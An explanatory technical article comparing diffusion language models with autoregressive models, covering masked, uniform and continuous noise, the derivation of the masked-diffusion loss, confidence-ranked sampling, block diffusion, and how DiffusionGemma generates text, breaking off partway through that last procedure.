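# Diffusion Language Models Compared with Autoregressive Models: Whole-Sequence Generation and Intervention During Generation

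## Background: writing left to right and writing by denoising

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can generate new text by sampling from those probabilities. Most language models in use are autoregressive (AR), meaning they generate text one small piece at a time, from left to right, and don't change a piece once they have generated it. Diffusion language models start with a full-length sequence of placeholders or random words and refine many positions together over several rounds until the text is readable. Both usually use the same kind of neural network, and developers often build a diffusion model by retraining an autoregressive one.

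### Tokens, transformers and forward passes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The network converts each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers), and does all further computation on these vectors.

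The network is almost always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Some layers apply the same rule to the vector at each position separately. Others, called attention layers, mix information across positions, as MIT's course notes *Transformers* explain. For each position, an attention layer computes a weight for each position it may draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that position's vector. In "the bank of the river", attention can carry information from "river" to "bank" and so settle which kind of bank is meant.

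After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and the field uses it as the basic unit of computation. The unit is rough because a pass that computes 256 positions does much more arithmetic than a pass that computes one.

### Autoregressive generation

Let a text x consist of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. An autoregressive model expresses the probability of the whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

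$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/8 as the first token, "cat" 1/32 after "The", "sat" 1/4 after "The cat", and "down" 1/4 after "The cat sat". The probability of the four-token text is then 1/8 × 1/32 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/4096.

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly for any distribution over texts, including texts whose opening depends on their ending. The restriction comes from how the model generates. It draws x₁, appends it to the input, draws x₂, and continues to the end. When it draws x₅, the probabilities may well reflect what is likely to follow, but x₆ has not been drawn yet, and once drawn it cannot change x₅.

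*dLLM*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists three consequences of generating text left to right. Generation time grows with the length of the output, the model cannot revise a token in place, and errors can build on one another because a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. The first two follow directly from writing one token at a time. The third is only a tendency, because an autoregressive model can still write a correction later in the text, as models that reason at length before answering often do. Filling a gap is also awkward for a left-to-right model, since the text after the gap has no natural place in the context.

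Training for next-token prediction requires causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A University of Washington lecture explains that a network with access to later tokens could simply copy the next one. Causal attention also makes training efficient, because one forward pass over a text yields a prediction at every position, each based on the true words before it. Bidirectional attention lets every position draw on both sides. In "the bank of the river", a bidirectional network can use "river" when it computes its vector for "bank", which a causal network cannot do.

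Causal attention also reduces the computation needed for generation by allowing a key-value cache. An attention layer computes a key and a value for each token. The key is used to determine how much weight other positions give the token, and the value is the content it passes on. Under causal attention, a token's key and value never depend on later tokens, so the system can store them and process only the newest token in each new forward pass. With bidirectional attention, a change at any position can alter the keys and values at all the others, so stored ones go out of date.

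The cache saves arithmetic, but the model must still run its passes one after another. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, when a chip serves one or a few users, moving the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the cache from memory to the processor takes far longer than computing with them. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in Google's announcement of DiffusionGemma, compare this to a typewriter that leaves the hardware waiting for the next keystroke. Large services avoid much of this idle time by processing many users' requests together.

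Autoregressive systems can also generate more than one token per forward pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts perhaps eight tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Good current methods produce 3 to 6 tokens per forward pass, according to the report, which is a fairer baseline than one token per pass for judging claims about the speed of diffusion.

Researchers have long compared language models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the inverse of the probability p(x), averaged per token:

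$$\text{perplexity}(x) = p(x)^{-1/n}$$

In the four-token example, perplexity is the fourth root of 4096, which is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each position. Lower perplexity is better. Autoregressive models give this number directly, but most diffusion models give only a bound on p(x), so researchers often have a separate autoregressive model score the generated text instead. This measure is called generative perplexity. Dieleman (2026) warns in *Continuous diffusion language models* that it favours whatever the scoring model is good at. A diffusion sampler can also trade variety for quality, so a paper that reports only quality may make a model look better than it is.

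### Diffusion, from images to text

Diffusion models first succeeded with images, in 2019 and 2020. Developers add random noise to a photograph in small steps until only static remains, a process that requires no learning. They then train a network on images at every level of noise to estimate the clean original. To generate a new image, the system starts from static and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time.

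Autoregression and denoising both break one hard task into many easier ones, but an autoregressive model divides the work by position in the sequence and a diffusion model divides it by noise level. A diffusion model therefore has a draft of the whole output from the first step, and the user can choose the number of steps separately from the length.

Text does not fit this scheme easily. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no slightly noisier version of the word "cat". Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an earlier post, *Diffusion language models* (2023), that diffusion works well on images partly because human vision is insensitive to fine detail, which lets training concentrate on the coarser structure that people notice. Language has no obvious equivalent. Researchers have nevertheless found three workable kinds of noise for text.

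Continuous diffusion adds noise to token embeddings rather than to the tokens themselves. If e is the embedding of a token and ε is random Gaussian noise, the corrupted vector is (1 − γ)ε + γe, where γ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The methods used for images then apply until the vectors have to be turned back into tokens. Real tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible vectors, so generation can drift into the empty regions between them, where rounding to the nearest token produces unrelated words. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recover tokens from denoised embeddings and identified this rounding as a primary reason continuous models had lagged. Some designs reduce the problem by having the network output probabilities over the vocabulary.

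Uniform diffusion works on the tokens directly and replaces some of them with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) gives the rule, in which α is the chance that the process leaves a token alone and V is the size of the vocabulary. The probability that token w has become token v is then:

$$q(v \mid w) = \begin{cases} \alpha + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{V} & \text{if } v = w \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\alpha}{V} & \text{if } v \neq w \end{cases}$$

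The upper line is slightly larger than α because the random draw can return the original token. With α = 0.7, each token has a 70% chance of being left alone and is otherwise replaced by a random one, so "The cat sat down" might become "The cat violin down". Nothing in the corrupted text marks "violin" as wrong, so the network has to work out from context which tokens are wrong and what should replace them. During generation, any position can change at any step. In his post *why diffusion language models are the future*, Dimitri von Rütte argues that uniform models can correct themselves for this reason. He acknowledges that they score worse than masked models on likelihood, the probability they assign to real text, although the gap shrinks with scale.

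Masked diffusion replaces tokens with a special mask symbol, written m here, so a token has only two possible fates:

$$q(v \mid w) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } v = w \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } v = m \end{cases}$$

The example becomes "The cat ▢ down". The mask shows where a token is missing, and in training every visible token is correct, so the network only has to fill in the masked ones. This makes the task easier to learn, but it also means that nothing marks a wrong token as wrong once the model has filled it in during generation. The corruption is absorbing, meaning that a masked token stays masked. In reverse, a filled position stays filled unless the sampler, the procedure that decides which predictions to keep, masks it again. Von Rütte's post attributes the field's heavy investment in masked diffusion to the likelihood gap.

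### Why continuous diffusion receded and returned

The first wave of continuous diffusion models for text came in 2022, starting with Diffusion-LM. Dieleman, who co-wrote two of that year's papers and says he is fond of the approach, recalls that it attracted researchers because they hoped to reuse the tools others were developing for images. After 2023, almost all new work used discrete noise, meaning masks or random tokens.

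Dieleman offers two explanations that he calls speculative. First, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers shifted their focus from theoretical elegance to matching strong autoregressive models, and discrete methods looked closer to those models. Second, in May 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated that their continuous model, Plaid, was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive baseline.

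In Dieleman's view, the return to continuous models is mainly about generating in very few steps. A discrete model draws the new tokens within each step independently of each other. If it must write a city's name in one step, and both "New York" and "Los Angeles" are plausible, it can produce "New Angeles". A continuous model can in principle avoid this, because a network can learn to map one draw of noise to a complete, consistent text. Flow maps, which compress many denoising steps into one or a few, spread quickly during 2025, and several groups applied them to language early in 2026. Fewer steps also make it easier to steer a model towards a chosen goal, either through further training or during generation.

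The evidence for the revival is mixed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively*, rebuilt Plaid with a modern architecture and estimated that it needs 20 times as much compute as autoregressive models, which is a large improvement but still a large gap. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, scaled the approach to 3 and 8 billion parameters, starting from the weights of autoregressive models, and reported mathematics and coding scores competitive with discrete diffusion and autoregressive baselines.

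Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) made a smaller comparison in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*. They trained several kinds of model under the same settings to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. A basic continuous model solved 4.4% of the test problems at its best sampling setting, against 28.3% for masked diffusion and 33.7% for uniform diffusion. Their own model, SemiCat, reached 32.9%. It caught up on this benchmark by revealing some tokens outright during the process, a feature borrowed from discrete diffusion. Longer training and a tuned sampler raised SemiCat to 49.9%, but the discrete baselines did not get the same treatment.

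### From BERT to DiffusionGemma

Work on discrete text denoising began before it was called "diffusion". In 2018 Google researchers published BERT, a bidirectional transformer trained to restore words hidden from a text. BERT hid a fixed share of the words, whereas a masked diffusion model trains on every share from almost none to all, which allows it to write from a fully masked sequence. In 2019 Mask-Predict used repeated masking and refilling for machine translation.

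The first discrete diffusion papers for text, on multinomial diffusion, SUNDAE and D3PM, followed in 2021. D3PM described corruption as a table of probabilities for changing one token into another. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) presents masked diffusion as one standard choice of that table. In February 2025, researchers in China released LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model trained from scratch. The commercial models Mercury and Gemini Diffusion appeared the same year. On June 10, 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma with openly downloadable weights. It uses uniform noise and refines text in blocks of 256 tokens.

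## How a masked diffusion model is trained and sampled

To train a masked diffusion model, developers hide some of the tokens in ordinary text, run the network once, and adjust its weights so that it gives the hidden tokens a higher probability. To generate text, a sampler runs the same network repeatedly on a sequence that starts out fully masked.

### The training exercise

For each training text x, the training program draws a random noise level t between 0 and 1. It replaces each token independently with the mask symbol with probability t, which gives a partly masked text z. Each token therefore stays unmasked with probability α = 1 − t.

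For the eight-token sentence "She fished from the bank of the river", the program masks two tokens on average at t = 0.25 and might produce "She fished ▢ the bank of the ▢". At t = 0.75 it masks six on average and might produce "▢ ▢ from ▢ ▢ of ▢ ▢". The model has plenty of context for filling the gaps in the first case, but in the second it is close to writing from scratch. Generation passes through every masking level in between, so training has to cover them all.

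The network reads z and outputs probabilities for the token at each position. Training then lowers the following number, called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,z_i=m} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

p_θ(x_i | z) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the true token at position i. The sum covers only the masked positions, and 𝔼 is the average over random draws of t and z. The term −log p is the cross-entropy, which is zero when the true token's probability is 1 and grows as that probability falls.

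Suppose the network receives "She fished ▢ the bank of the ▢" and gives "from" a probability of 1/4 and "river" 1/2. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 2 bits and 1 bit, or 3 bits in total. The program masked a quarter of the sentence, so dividing by t = 0.25 scales this loss up to an estimate of 12 bits for the whole sentence.

*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan et al., 2024) derives a general version of this loss for the model MDLM. The general loss takes the form above when α = 1 − t. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) uses this simpler form to train LLaDA, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min et al., 2026) keeps it unchanged for LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA.

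### Deriving the loss from the likelihood

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying n next-token probabilities. A masked diffusion model reaches a text x through a chain c of partly masked texts that begins with masks only, and very many chains end in the same x. The probability of x is the sum over all of them, which is far too many to compute. The forward masking process, written q, gives a way round this, because it starts from x and produces only chains that lead to x:

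$$-\log p_\theta(x) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x, c)}{q(c \mid x)}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log \frac{p_\theta(x, c)}{q(c \mid x)}\right]$$

This is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. With the minus signs, the right-hand side is an upper bound on −log p_θ(x), which is equivalent to a lower bound on the likelihood.

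The right-hand side splits into one term for each step of the chain and one term for each end. With masking, both end terms vanish. The noisy end consists only of masks under both the model and the forward process, and when the steps are very small, no masks remain after the last step.

The remaining term is the loss for a single step from noise level t down to a slightly lower level s. A token is masked at level s with probability s and at level t with probability t. Masks never disappear in the forward direction, so every token masked at s is also masked at t. A token masked at t is therefore still masked at s with probability s/t, and visible with probability (t − s)/t. If it is visible, it is the true token.

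The model copies this rule but does not have the true token, so it spreads the probability (t − s)/t over the vocabulary according to the network's predictions. The cost of the step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. To compute it, take each outcome's true probability, multiply it by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's, and add the results. For the outcome "still masked", both probabilities are s/t, so the logarithm is zero. For the outcome "visible", the factor (t − s)/t cancels inside the logarithm, and this remains:

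$$\frac{t-s}{t}\,\bigl(-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\bigr)$$

A token that is already visible adds nothing to the sum, because the model and the true process both leave it unchanged. With N equal steps, each step's term has a factor t − s = 1/N, so adding up the terms amounts to averaging over t. As N grows, the sum approaches the training loss.

The weight 1/t is therefore the rate at which the reverse process uncovers the remaining masks. Lowering the noise level by one percentage point uncovers one mask in 80 when 80% of the tokens are masked, and one in 10 when 10% are masked.

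More steps make the bound tighter, and *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (2024) reaches the tightest version by letting the number of steps go to infinity. In practice the difference is small. For one of Sahoo and colleagues' small models, the perplexity bound was 27.19 with a thousand steps and 27.04 in the infinite limit. Constraining the network's output to match what is already known from the theory mattered more. Sahoo and colleagues set the predicted probability of the mask symbol to zero and had the output copy every visible token. Without the copying, the thousand-step bound rose to 28.56.

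Published perplexities for masked diffusion carry a "≤" sign because the loss gives only an upper bound. On a benchmark of news sentences, Sahoo and colleagues' model reached ≤27.04 and an autoregressive model reached 22.32 after each had trained on 33 billion tokens. After 327 billion tokens, the figures were ≤23.00 and 20.86. Some of the difference may come from the bound being loose and some from worse prediction by the diffusion model, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

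### Why the network can predict in any order

The loss can also be sorted by the number of masked tokens instead of by noise level. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, did this. Many noise levels can leave exactly k of n tokens masked. Multiplying the weight 1/t by the chance of exactly k masks and averaging over t gives a simple result:

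$$\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\;t^{k}(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{k}$$

The loss then becomes a sum over k, in which z has exactly k masks at random positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i:\,z_i=m} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

Each term is the average loss for predicting one masked token when k are missing. If a model writes the text one token at a time in a random order, the first prediction has n tokens missing, the second n − 1, and the last has one. The sum of the terms is the total loss of these predictions, averaged over all possible orders. Masked diffusion training is therefore the same as training an autoregressive model for every order at once, with one set of weights. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves the same equivalence.

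A masked diffusion model has to learn many more predictions than an autoregressive model does. For an eight-token sentence, an autoregressive model learns eight predictions, one for each prefix. A masked model may have to predict any of the eight positions given any subset of the other seven, which makes 8 × 128 = 1,024 different predictions.

The equivalence also shows where the slack in the bound comes from. For example, a network might assign a two-token text a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 when it predicts the first token first, and 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32 when it predicts the second token first. A sampler that picks the order at random produces the text with the average probability, 5/64 or about 0.078. The loss instead averages the negative log-probabilities, 3 bits and 5 bits, to get 4 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/16 or about 0.063. The gap would close if both orders gave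 the same probability, as the chain rule requires of any true distribution. Training pushes the network towards that agreement but does not guarantee it.

Zheng and colleagues also concluded that the best possible network needs no separate signal for t, because the number of masks in the input already shows how noisy the text is. Sahoo and colleagues found similar perplexities with and without it. Zheng's group argued that "masked language model" would be a better name, and that the diffusion framework adds theory but little practical benefit.

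iLLaDA's developers use the freedom of order to answer multiple-choice questions. For each candidate answer they begin with masks and reveal its tokens one at a time, always choosing the position where the network gives the candidate's own token the highest probability. They add up the logarithms of those probabilities and pick the candidate with the highest total. This is not a likelihood, because the order depends on the answer under test, but it beat the likelihood bound by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks.

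### The recipes of LLaDA and iLLaDA

Developers train these models much as they train autoregressive ones, but with a different loss. They first train on a very large body of general text (pre-training), then on example instructions with good replies (fine-tuning). LLaDA's transformer resembles that of Meta's autoregressive model LLaMA 3, except that each position can also draw on later ones. Pre-training took 130,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Nie and colleagues ran it once, without tuning the settings, and describe the computing time as similar to that of an autoregressive model of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

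| | LLaDA (2025) | iLLaDA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.02 billion | 7.62 billion |
| Pre-training text | 2.3 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Maximum length | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Practice with shorter texts | 1% of the data cut to a random length | 30% of sequences split in two at random |
| Fine-tuning data | 4.5 million prompt–reply pairs, 3 passes | 25 billion tokens, 12 passes |
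| Tokens open to masking in fine-tuning | the reply only | prompt, reply and end token |

The extra pre-training text is the largest change, but the change to fine-tuning is more relevant to how the models generate. LLaDA's fine-tuning keeps the prompt visible and masks only the reply. Replies differ in length, so it pads the shorter ones in each batch with end-of-text tokens and trains the network to predict the padding too. iLLaDA's fine-tuning instead joins all the examples into one long stream, with a single end token after each, and masks tokens anywhere in it, as in pre-training. Scores generally kept improving over the 12 passes through the data, and the developers stopped there only because they ran out of computing power.

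iLLaDA also shares keys and values among groups of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), with 8 sets in place of LLaDA's 32. LLaDA's developers had considered their model incompatible with a key-value cache and saw no reason to economise on them. By 2026 several groups had adapted caching to diffusion models, and fewer keys and values mean a smaller cache.

Instead of training from scratch, developers can take a finished autoregressive model, let each position attend to later ones, and continue pre-training with the masked loss, according to the dLLM article in ICLR Blogposts. One group described in the article gives the attention layers a higher learning rate than the layers that process each position separately, so that the network learns to look in both directions without losing its knowledge of the world. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build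 A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, list Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion, built from Mistral and Nemotron models, as a masked model of this kind.

The saving matters because a causal network makes a useful prediction at every position in each forward pass, while the masked loss counts only the masked positions, half of them on average. An earlier study by LLaDA's developers estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. They later cautioned against relying on that figure because it uses only a bound on the diffusion model's likelihood, and because likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on actual tasks. They also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of about 1.5 billion parameters each, with the same architecture and data, and compared LLaDA with a slightly smaller autoregressive model trained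 on the same data. The two kinds of model performed similarly overall on six tasks. However, neither LLaDA nor iLLaDA, at 8 billion parameters, has an autoregressive counterpart of the same size trained on the same data.

### The sampling loop

The derivation of the loss already contains a sampler. Going from noise level t to s, the sampler fills each masked position with probability (t − s)/t, using a token drawn from the network's predictions, and leaves it masked otherwise. Which positions it fills is pure chance. Nearly all current models replace this chance with a ranking by confidence:

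1. Choose an output length n and a number of steps N, and place n masks after the prompt.
2. Run the network once on the prompt and the whole output.
3. At each masked position, take the most probable token as the provisional prediction, and record its probability as the confidence.
4. Keep the most confident predictions, as many as the schedule allows, and leave the other positions masked.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no masks remain, then delete everything after the first end-of-text token.

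LLaDA's developers call the fourth step "low-confidence remasking", although it only returns positions to the masked state they were in before the step. Their printed pseudocode mistakenly masks as many positions as it should keep, so the last step would mask the entire text.

The ranking departs from the theory, since Nie and colleagues acknowledge that positions should in principle be chosen purely at random. The likelihood bound therefore no longer describes the generated text. They adopted the ranking because it improved results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA's pre-trained version solved 52.3% with random positions and 64.7% with ranked ones. Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion model now relies on some confidence rule.

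Some samplers measure the network's confidence by the probability of its top token. Others use entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability, or the margin between the top two tokens. These measures can disagree. Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 at one position, while at another it gives one token 0.50 and fifty others 0.01 each. The top probability is the same at both positions, but the network is more confident at the first by entropy (1.2 bits against 3.8) and at the second by margin (0.49 against 0.05).

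### Steps, schedule, temperature and length

The number of steps determines the trade-off between speed and quality. In some tests, LLaDA generated 512 tokens in 256 steps, or two tokens per forward pass. Its accuracy on mathematics and coding problems rose as the number of steps increased towards the number of tokens. The main benchmark results for the fine-tuned model used as many steps as tokens, which gives one token per forward pass, the same as ordinary autoregressive generation. Using more steps than tokens need not add forward passes, because each position changes only once and the sampler can reuse the last output when nothing has changed.

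The schedule sets how many tokens to keep at each step. LLaDA keeps an equal number every time. Other samplers keep every prediction above a confidence threshold, with a minimum number per step so generation cannot stall. A third kind keeps few tokens early, more in the middle and few at the end, which gives the model more steps early on to settle the overall content.

Temperature controls randomness. The sampler divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. LLaDA's published algorithm always takes the top token, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. If the sampler also ranks positions, the same prompt and settings give the same output every time.

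Zheng and colleagues showed that the usual 32-bit arithmetic distorts the random draw, which unintentionally lowers the temperature and makes the output less varied. This improved the generative perplexity of earlier masked models, and Zheng's group attributes their reported advantage over autoregressive models to the distortion. It is an example of the trade between variety and quality that Dieleman warns about.

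Length is the most awkward setting, because the number of masks must be fixed before generation starts. LLaDA allows plenty of room, and the model fills the surplus with end tokens, which the sampler deletes. The chosen length then has little effect on accuracy. With 256, 512 and 1,024 positions, the fine-tuned model solved 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3% of the GSM8K problems, respectively. Longer settings do require more computation, since every forward pass also processes the unused positions.

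Because the padding put so many end tokens in LLaDA's fine-tuning data, ranking positions by confidence across the whole answer produced far too many of them. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.0% when positions were chosen at random and 12.9% when they were ranked by confidence. Generating the answer in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, with ranking inside each block, raised it to 73.8%. iLLaDA's sampler also works in blocks. It adds a block of masks, fills it, and stops if the block contains an end token. Otherwise it adds another block, so the only length to set in advance is an upper limit.

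### Eight tokens in four steps

Suppose a user asks "Where did Ana fish?" and the sampler starts with eight masks, filling two per step over four steps. Suppose also that the network's predictions for positions 5 and 8 reflect five possible word pairs, with these invented probabilities: "deck … boat" 0.35, "bank … river" 0.32, "edge … lake" 0.15, "edge … river" 0.10 and "side … river" 0.08.

At the start, the network predicts each position separately. The most likely word at position 5 is "deck", with probability 0.35. At position 8 it is "river", with probability 0.50, the sum of the probabilities of the three pairs that contain it. For simplicity, this example assumes that the other words in the sentence do not change these probabilities.

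In the table, bold marks the two tokens that the sampler keeps at each step. A word without a number is already fixed.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **She 0.93** | **fished 0.88** | from 0.44 | the 0.80 | deck 0.35 | of 0.74 | the 0.78 | river 0.50 |
| 2 | She | fished | from 0.45 | **the 0.86** | deck 0.35 | of 0.79 | **the 0.84** | river 0.50 |
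| 3 | She | fished | from 0.46 | the | deck 0.35 | **of 0.92** | the | **river 0.50** |
| 4 | She | fished | **from 0.58** | the | **bank 0.64** | of | the | river |

The provisional prediction at position 5 is "deck" through the first three steps. Once the sampler keeps "river" at position 8, only pairs containing "river" remain possible. The probability of "bank" becomes 0.32 divided by 0.50, or 0.64, and the probability of "deck" drops to zero. A word near the end of the sentence has changed the prediction for a word in the middle, and the result is "She fished from the bank of the river".

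An autoregressive model that has the same probabilities and always takes the most likely token fills position 5 first. It writes "deck", which makes "boat" certain, and produces "She fished from the deck of the boat". Both sentences make sense, but the autoregressive one is slightly more probable, since its pair has probability 0.35 against 0.32. The confidence rule chose "river" because that word appears in three different pairs, so choosing by confidence does not always produce the most probable text.

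The example also follows a pattern described in the ICLR Blogposts article. Predictable words such as "the" and "of" score high, so a confidence-ranked sampler often fixes the grammatical frame of a sentence before its content. The content words then have to fit a frame that the sampler can no longer change. The step size also affects the output. If the sampler had filled positions 5 and 8 in the same step, it would have written "the deck of the river".

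### What is global, and what is not

At every step the network uses the prompt and every token the sampler has kept, on both sides of each gap, so each prediction is global. An autoregressive model choosing the fifth word can use four words of its answer, but in step 4 above the network could use six, three of them to the right of the gap.

The plain sampler carries forward only the tokens it keeps and discards its other predictions. In step 2, the network's input at position 5 was a mask, with no record that "deck" had been the most likely token there, at probability 0.35. The model produces a full draft at every step, but it computes each new draft from the kept tokens alone.

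Kept tokens are final, because the reverse process only fills masked positions. LLaDA's sampler enforces this by giving each kept token a confidence of 1, so it always ranks at the top. The network is also not trained to revise tokens, since the standard loss ignores its outputs at visible positions, according to *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025). If the sampler keeps a wrong token, the network therefore fills every remaining position as if that token were correct, unless the developers add remasking or use uniform noise.

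## How global the generation is in current systems

Most current diffusion language models refine one block of text at a time rather than a whole answer. A block is typically 32 tokens long, or 256 in DiffusionGemma. The model writes the blocks from left to right, much as an autoregressive model writes tokens, and uses diffusion only inside each block. At any moment, it can change only a sentence or two, or a few paragraphs in DiffusionGemma's case. Even inside a block, models tend to fill positions from left to right without being required to.

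### Block diffusion

Suppose a text x consists of B blocks. Write x^b for the tokens in block b and x^{<b} for everything before it. A block diffusion model expresses the probability of the text as

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{b=1}^{B} p_\theta(x^{b} \mid x^{<b})$$

Each factor is a diffusion process over one block, and all the factors share one set of weights. The formula is autoregressive when each block is a single token, and it becomes ordinary masked diffusion when one block covers the whole text. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) shows that the training loss changes little. During training, the program masks tokens inside one block, leaves all earlier blocks visible, and leaves later blocks out of the input.

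Block length determines which words can influence each other. In "She fished from the bank of the river", blocks of four tokens put "bank" and "river" in the same block, so the model can generate "river" first and choose "bank" to fit. With blocks of two, the fifth word becomes final before the block containing the eighth exists. Under the invented probabilities used earlier for this sentence, the model would then write "deck" and later "boat", as the autoregressive model did.

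Blocks make exact caching possible. Attention runs in both directions inside a block but only backwards between blocks, so the keys and values of a finished block don't depend on later text. The system stores them and runs each forward pass over only the current block. Generating in blocks also removes the need to fix the output length in advance, as it does in iLLaDA's sampler. Hou and Kwok distinguish block diffusion from sampling an ordinary masked model in blocks, which is the method used with LLaDA. LLaDA was trained on whole sequences, and its sampler has to process the full sequence at every step.

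The tradeoff is that the model cannot change a finished block. For example, DiffusionGemma needs eight blocks for a 2,000-token answer, and by the eighth it can no longer revise the first 1,792 tokens. *Set Diffusion* (2026) lists further limitations of rigid blocks, including that the model must complete each block before it starts the next and cannot fill a gap at an arbitrary point in the text.

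Fast-dLLM v2 is a block diffusion version of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, and LLaDA 2.1 is a later, block-based relative of LLaDA.

| Model | Noise | Block length | Can an accepted token change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | masks | whole text in training, often 32 in sampling | no |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | masks | 32, filled 8 at a time | no |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | masks | 32 | no |
| LLaDA 2.1 | masks and random tokens | 32 | yes |
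| DiffusionGemma | random tokens | 256 | yes |

### Why strong systems start from autoregressive weights

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, observe that recent high-performing diffusion models typically start from the weights of a strong autoregressive model. The main reason is that this makes training cheaper. Hou and Kwok give the example of Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens and converted to Fast-dLLM v2 with 1 billion. Converting Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma took less than 10% as many tokens as training Gemma 4, and preserved its long context window and ability to read images. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls starting from an existing model a pragmatic choice that gives up some quality for much cheaper training.

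Starting this way probably makes the models less global. Hou and Kwok argue that so small a dose of new training does not fully overwrite the left-to-right habits of the old model. They add a second reason, which concerns what the network sees in training. When a model writes strictly from left to right, every token before the current position is visible and everything from that position on is a mask. Take a block of L tokens in which the first k are visible. Random masking at noise level t produces this exact pattern with probability t^{L−k}(1 − t)^k, and averaging over all noise levels gives

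$$\int_0^1 t^{L-k}(1-t)^{k}\,dt = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}$$

For a block of 32 tokens, this chance is about 3% when k = 0 and 0.1% when k = 1, but only about 5 in 100 billion in the middle of the block. For a masked model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the chance at the middle of the text is about 10⁻³¹⁰. Hou and Kwok therefore also measure how closely the average training pattern resembles the left-to-right one. In ordinary masked training, half of the other positions match on average. In block training, 75% match in the second block and 95% in the tenth. Most of that rise comes from the growing stretch of finished text, so it is little evidence of left-to-right order within the block.

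They then tested the two kinds of model on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using blocks of 32 tokens and filling one token per step. For SDAR, a block model converted from an autoregressive one, a sampler that always filled the leftmost mask beat the best confidence-based sampler by 1.9 points. For LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch on whole sequences, the same rule was the worst of those tested, 4.2 points behind the best. But LLaDA also tended to fill masks from left to right when the sampler did not fix the order. On average, 70% of its choices were within two positions of strict left-to-right order, compared with 75% for SDAR. Autoregressive weights strengthen this left-to-right tendency but are not its only source.

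### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion, so its canvas (the 256-token block that it refines) starts as random vocabulary tokens and never contains a mask. The network is a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters: about 3.8 billion of 25.2 billion. The same weights do two jobs. With causal attention they encode text that is already final, and with bidirectional attention they refine the canvas. Generation goes as follows:

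1. Run the network over the prompt with causal attention and store the keys and values in the cache.
2. Fill a canvas with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
3. Run the network over the canvas with bidirectional attention, reading the prompt from the cache, and get a probability for every token at every position.
4. Convert these probabilities into a set of vectors for the next pass to read.
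5. Draw a token at every position. Keep the draws where the network is most certain, as measured by entropy, and put a fresh random token everywhere else.
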